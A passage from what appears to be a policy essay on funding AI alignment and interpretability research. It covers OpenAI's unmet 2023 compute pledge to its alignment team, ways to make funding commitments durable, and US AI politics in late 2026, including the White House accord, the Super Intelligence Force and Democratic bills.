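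Milestones would also have a drawback, because researchers would choose problems that produce a good score within two years. They might neglect the faults that are hardest to test for, which could be the most dangerous. A team trying to understand a small model completely might have nothing to show at the first deadline. The programme could reserve perhaps a fifth of its money for such work, with long contracts and a few trusted experts to choose the projects. Some of that money would be wasted, but the waste would be limited, and the weak projects would not set the standards for everyone else.

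### Keeping a promise for years

In July 2023 OpenAI announced an alignment team and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured up to that date.

In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team had never received close to the pledged 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI continued safety research in other teams, so the pledge may have had some effect, but nobody outside the company can measure it.

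The wording made the promise easy to break because it didn't say whether the team would get its share at once, in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end. The promise also covered much less than many people assumed. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023, it had promised 20. If its capacity grew to 1,000 units by 2027, those 20 units would be only 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI also couldn't use the alignment team's chips for its products, which became more valuable after it made the promise.

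A better pledge would commit the company to giving an independent operator a set amount of computing time each quarter, and the operator would publish how much it received. If the company fell behind, the public would learn of it within three months from the operator's figures rather than from departing staff.

Governments also break long-term promises. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993, after spending about $2 billion on it. Most American research agencies depend on a new budget every year, so a programme can end because Congress doesn't renew it. Instead of spending $300 million a year for ten years, Congress could pay $3 billion into an independent fund at the start. A later Congress could then take back what was left only by passing a law. Britain gave ARIA similar protection, since the law that created it bars ministers from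 dissolving it for ten years.

A programme can have guaranteed money and still use staged funding, which depends on being able to stop paying for a project. The guarantee can cover the whole fund while the board remains free to move money between projects. Researchers would know that the programme would still exist in eight years, but they couldn't be sure it would still be paying for their own idea.

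### American politics in late 2026

The president of the United States opposes strict regulation of AI, while the incoming Congress wants more regulation. Neither has proposed a large research programme.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

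The accord provides no money for research, but it now has some deadlines. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls are supposed to monitor the models' alignment in critical areas. Companies may well spend more on interpretability to meet such a standard, but they can also meet it by monitoring their models' behaviour. The accord doesn't oblige them to share what they learn with outside scientists.

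The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a committee of senior officials. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it "will not function as an AI research laboratory". Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads it, said that Trump had insisted on keeping the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He argued that being first would also help the country deal with the dangers. A research programme under his direction would probably face pressure to prioritise capability from the start.

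The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws or rules. Model control and accountability could include interpretability. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

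The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so any law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading proposals are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reporting and transparency rules, with no research fund among them.

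The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, one of the more radical bills, could hinder research. It would pause advanced AI development until a new government department had safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Taken literally, this would stop researchers from planting faults in those models to test their methods. A short exemption for approved safety research would solve the problem.

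The proposals that do include research money either provide little or don't specify an amount. Roll Call reports that the bill to put the testing centre into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The $120 million total is 0.5% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Much of the money would go to testing and standards anyway.

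The same House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This pilot scheme gives researchers and students access to computing power and data, and Obernolte wants it to help them develop "safe and trustworthy AI". It could support many interpretability projects, but they would compete with every other kind of AI research. The committee also approved a bill to have the National Science Foundation support training people to build trustworthy AI.

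These votes suggest that research money would meet less resistance than regulation. Trump objects to rules that might slow American companies down, and a fund for interpretability would not do that. His 2025 AI Action Plan recommended an interpretability programme but gave it no budget. The Force may not ask for a budget either. Its charter requires it to recommend ways to improve the government's response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews, and its report is due in February 2027.
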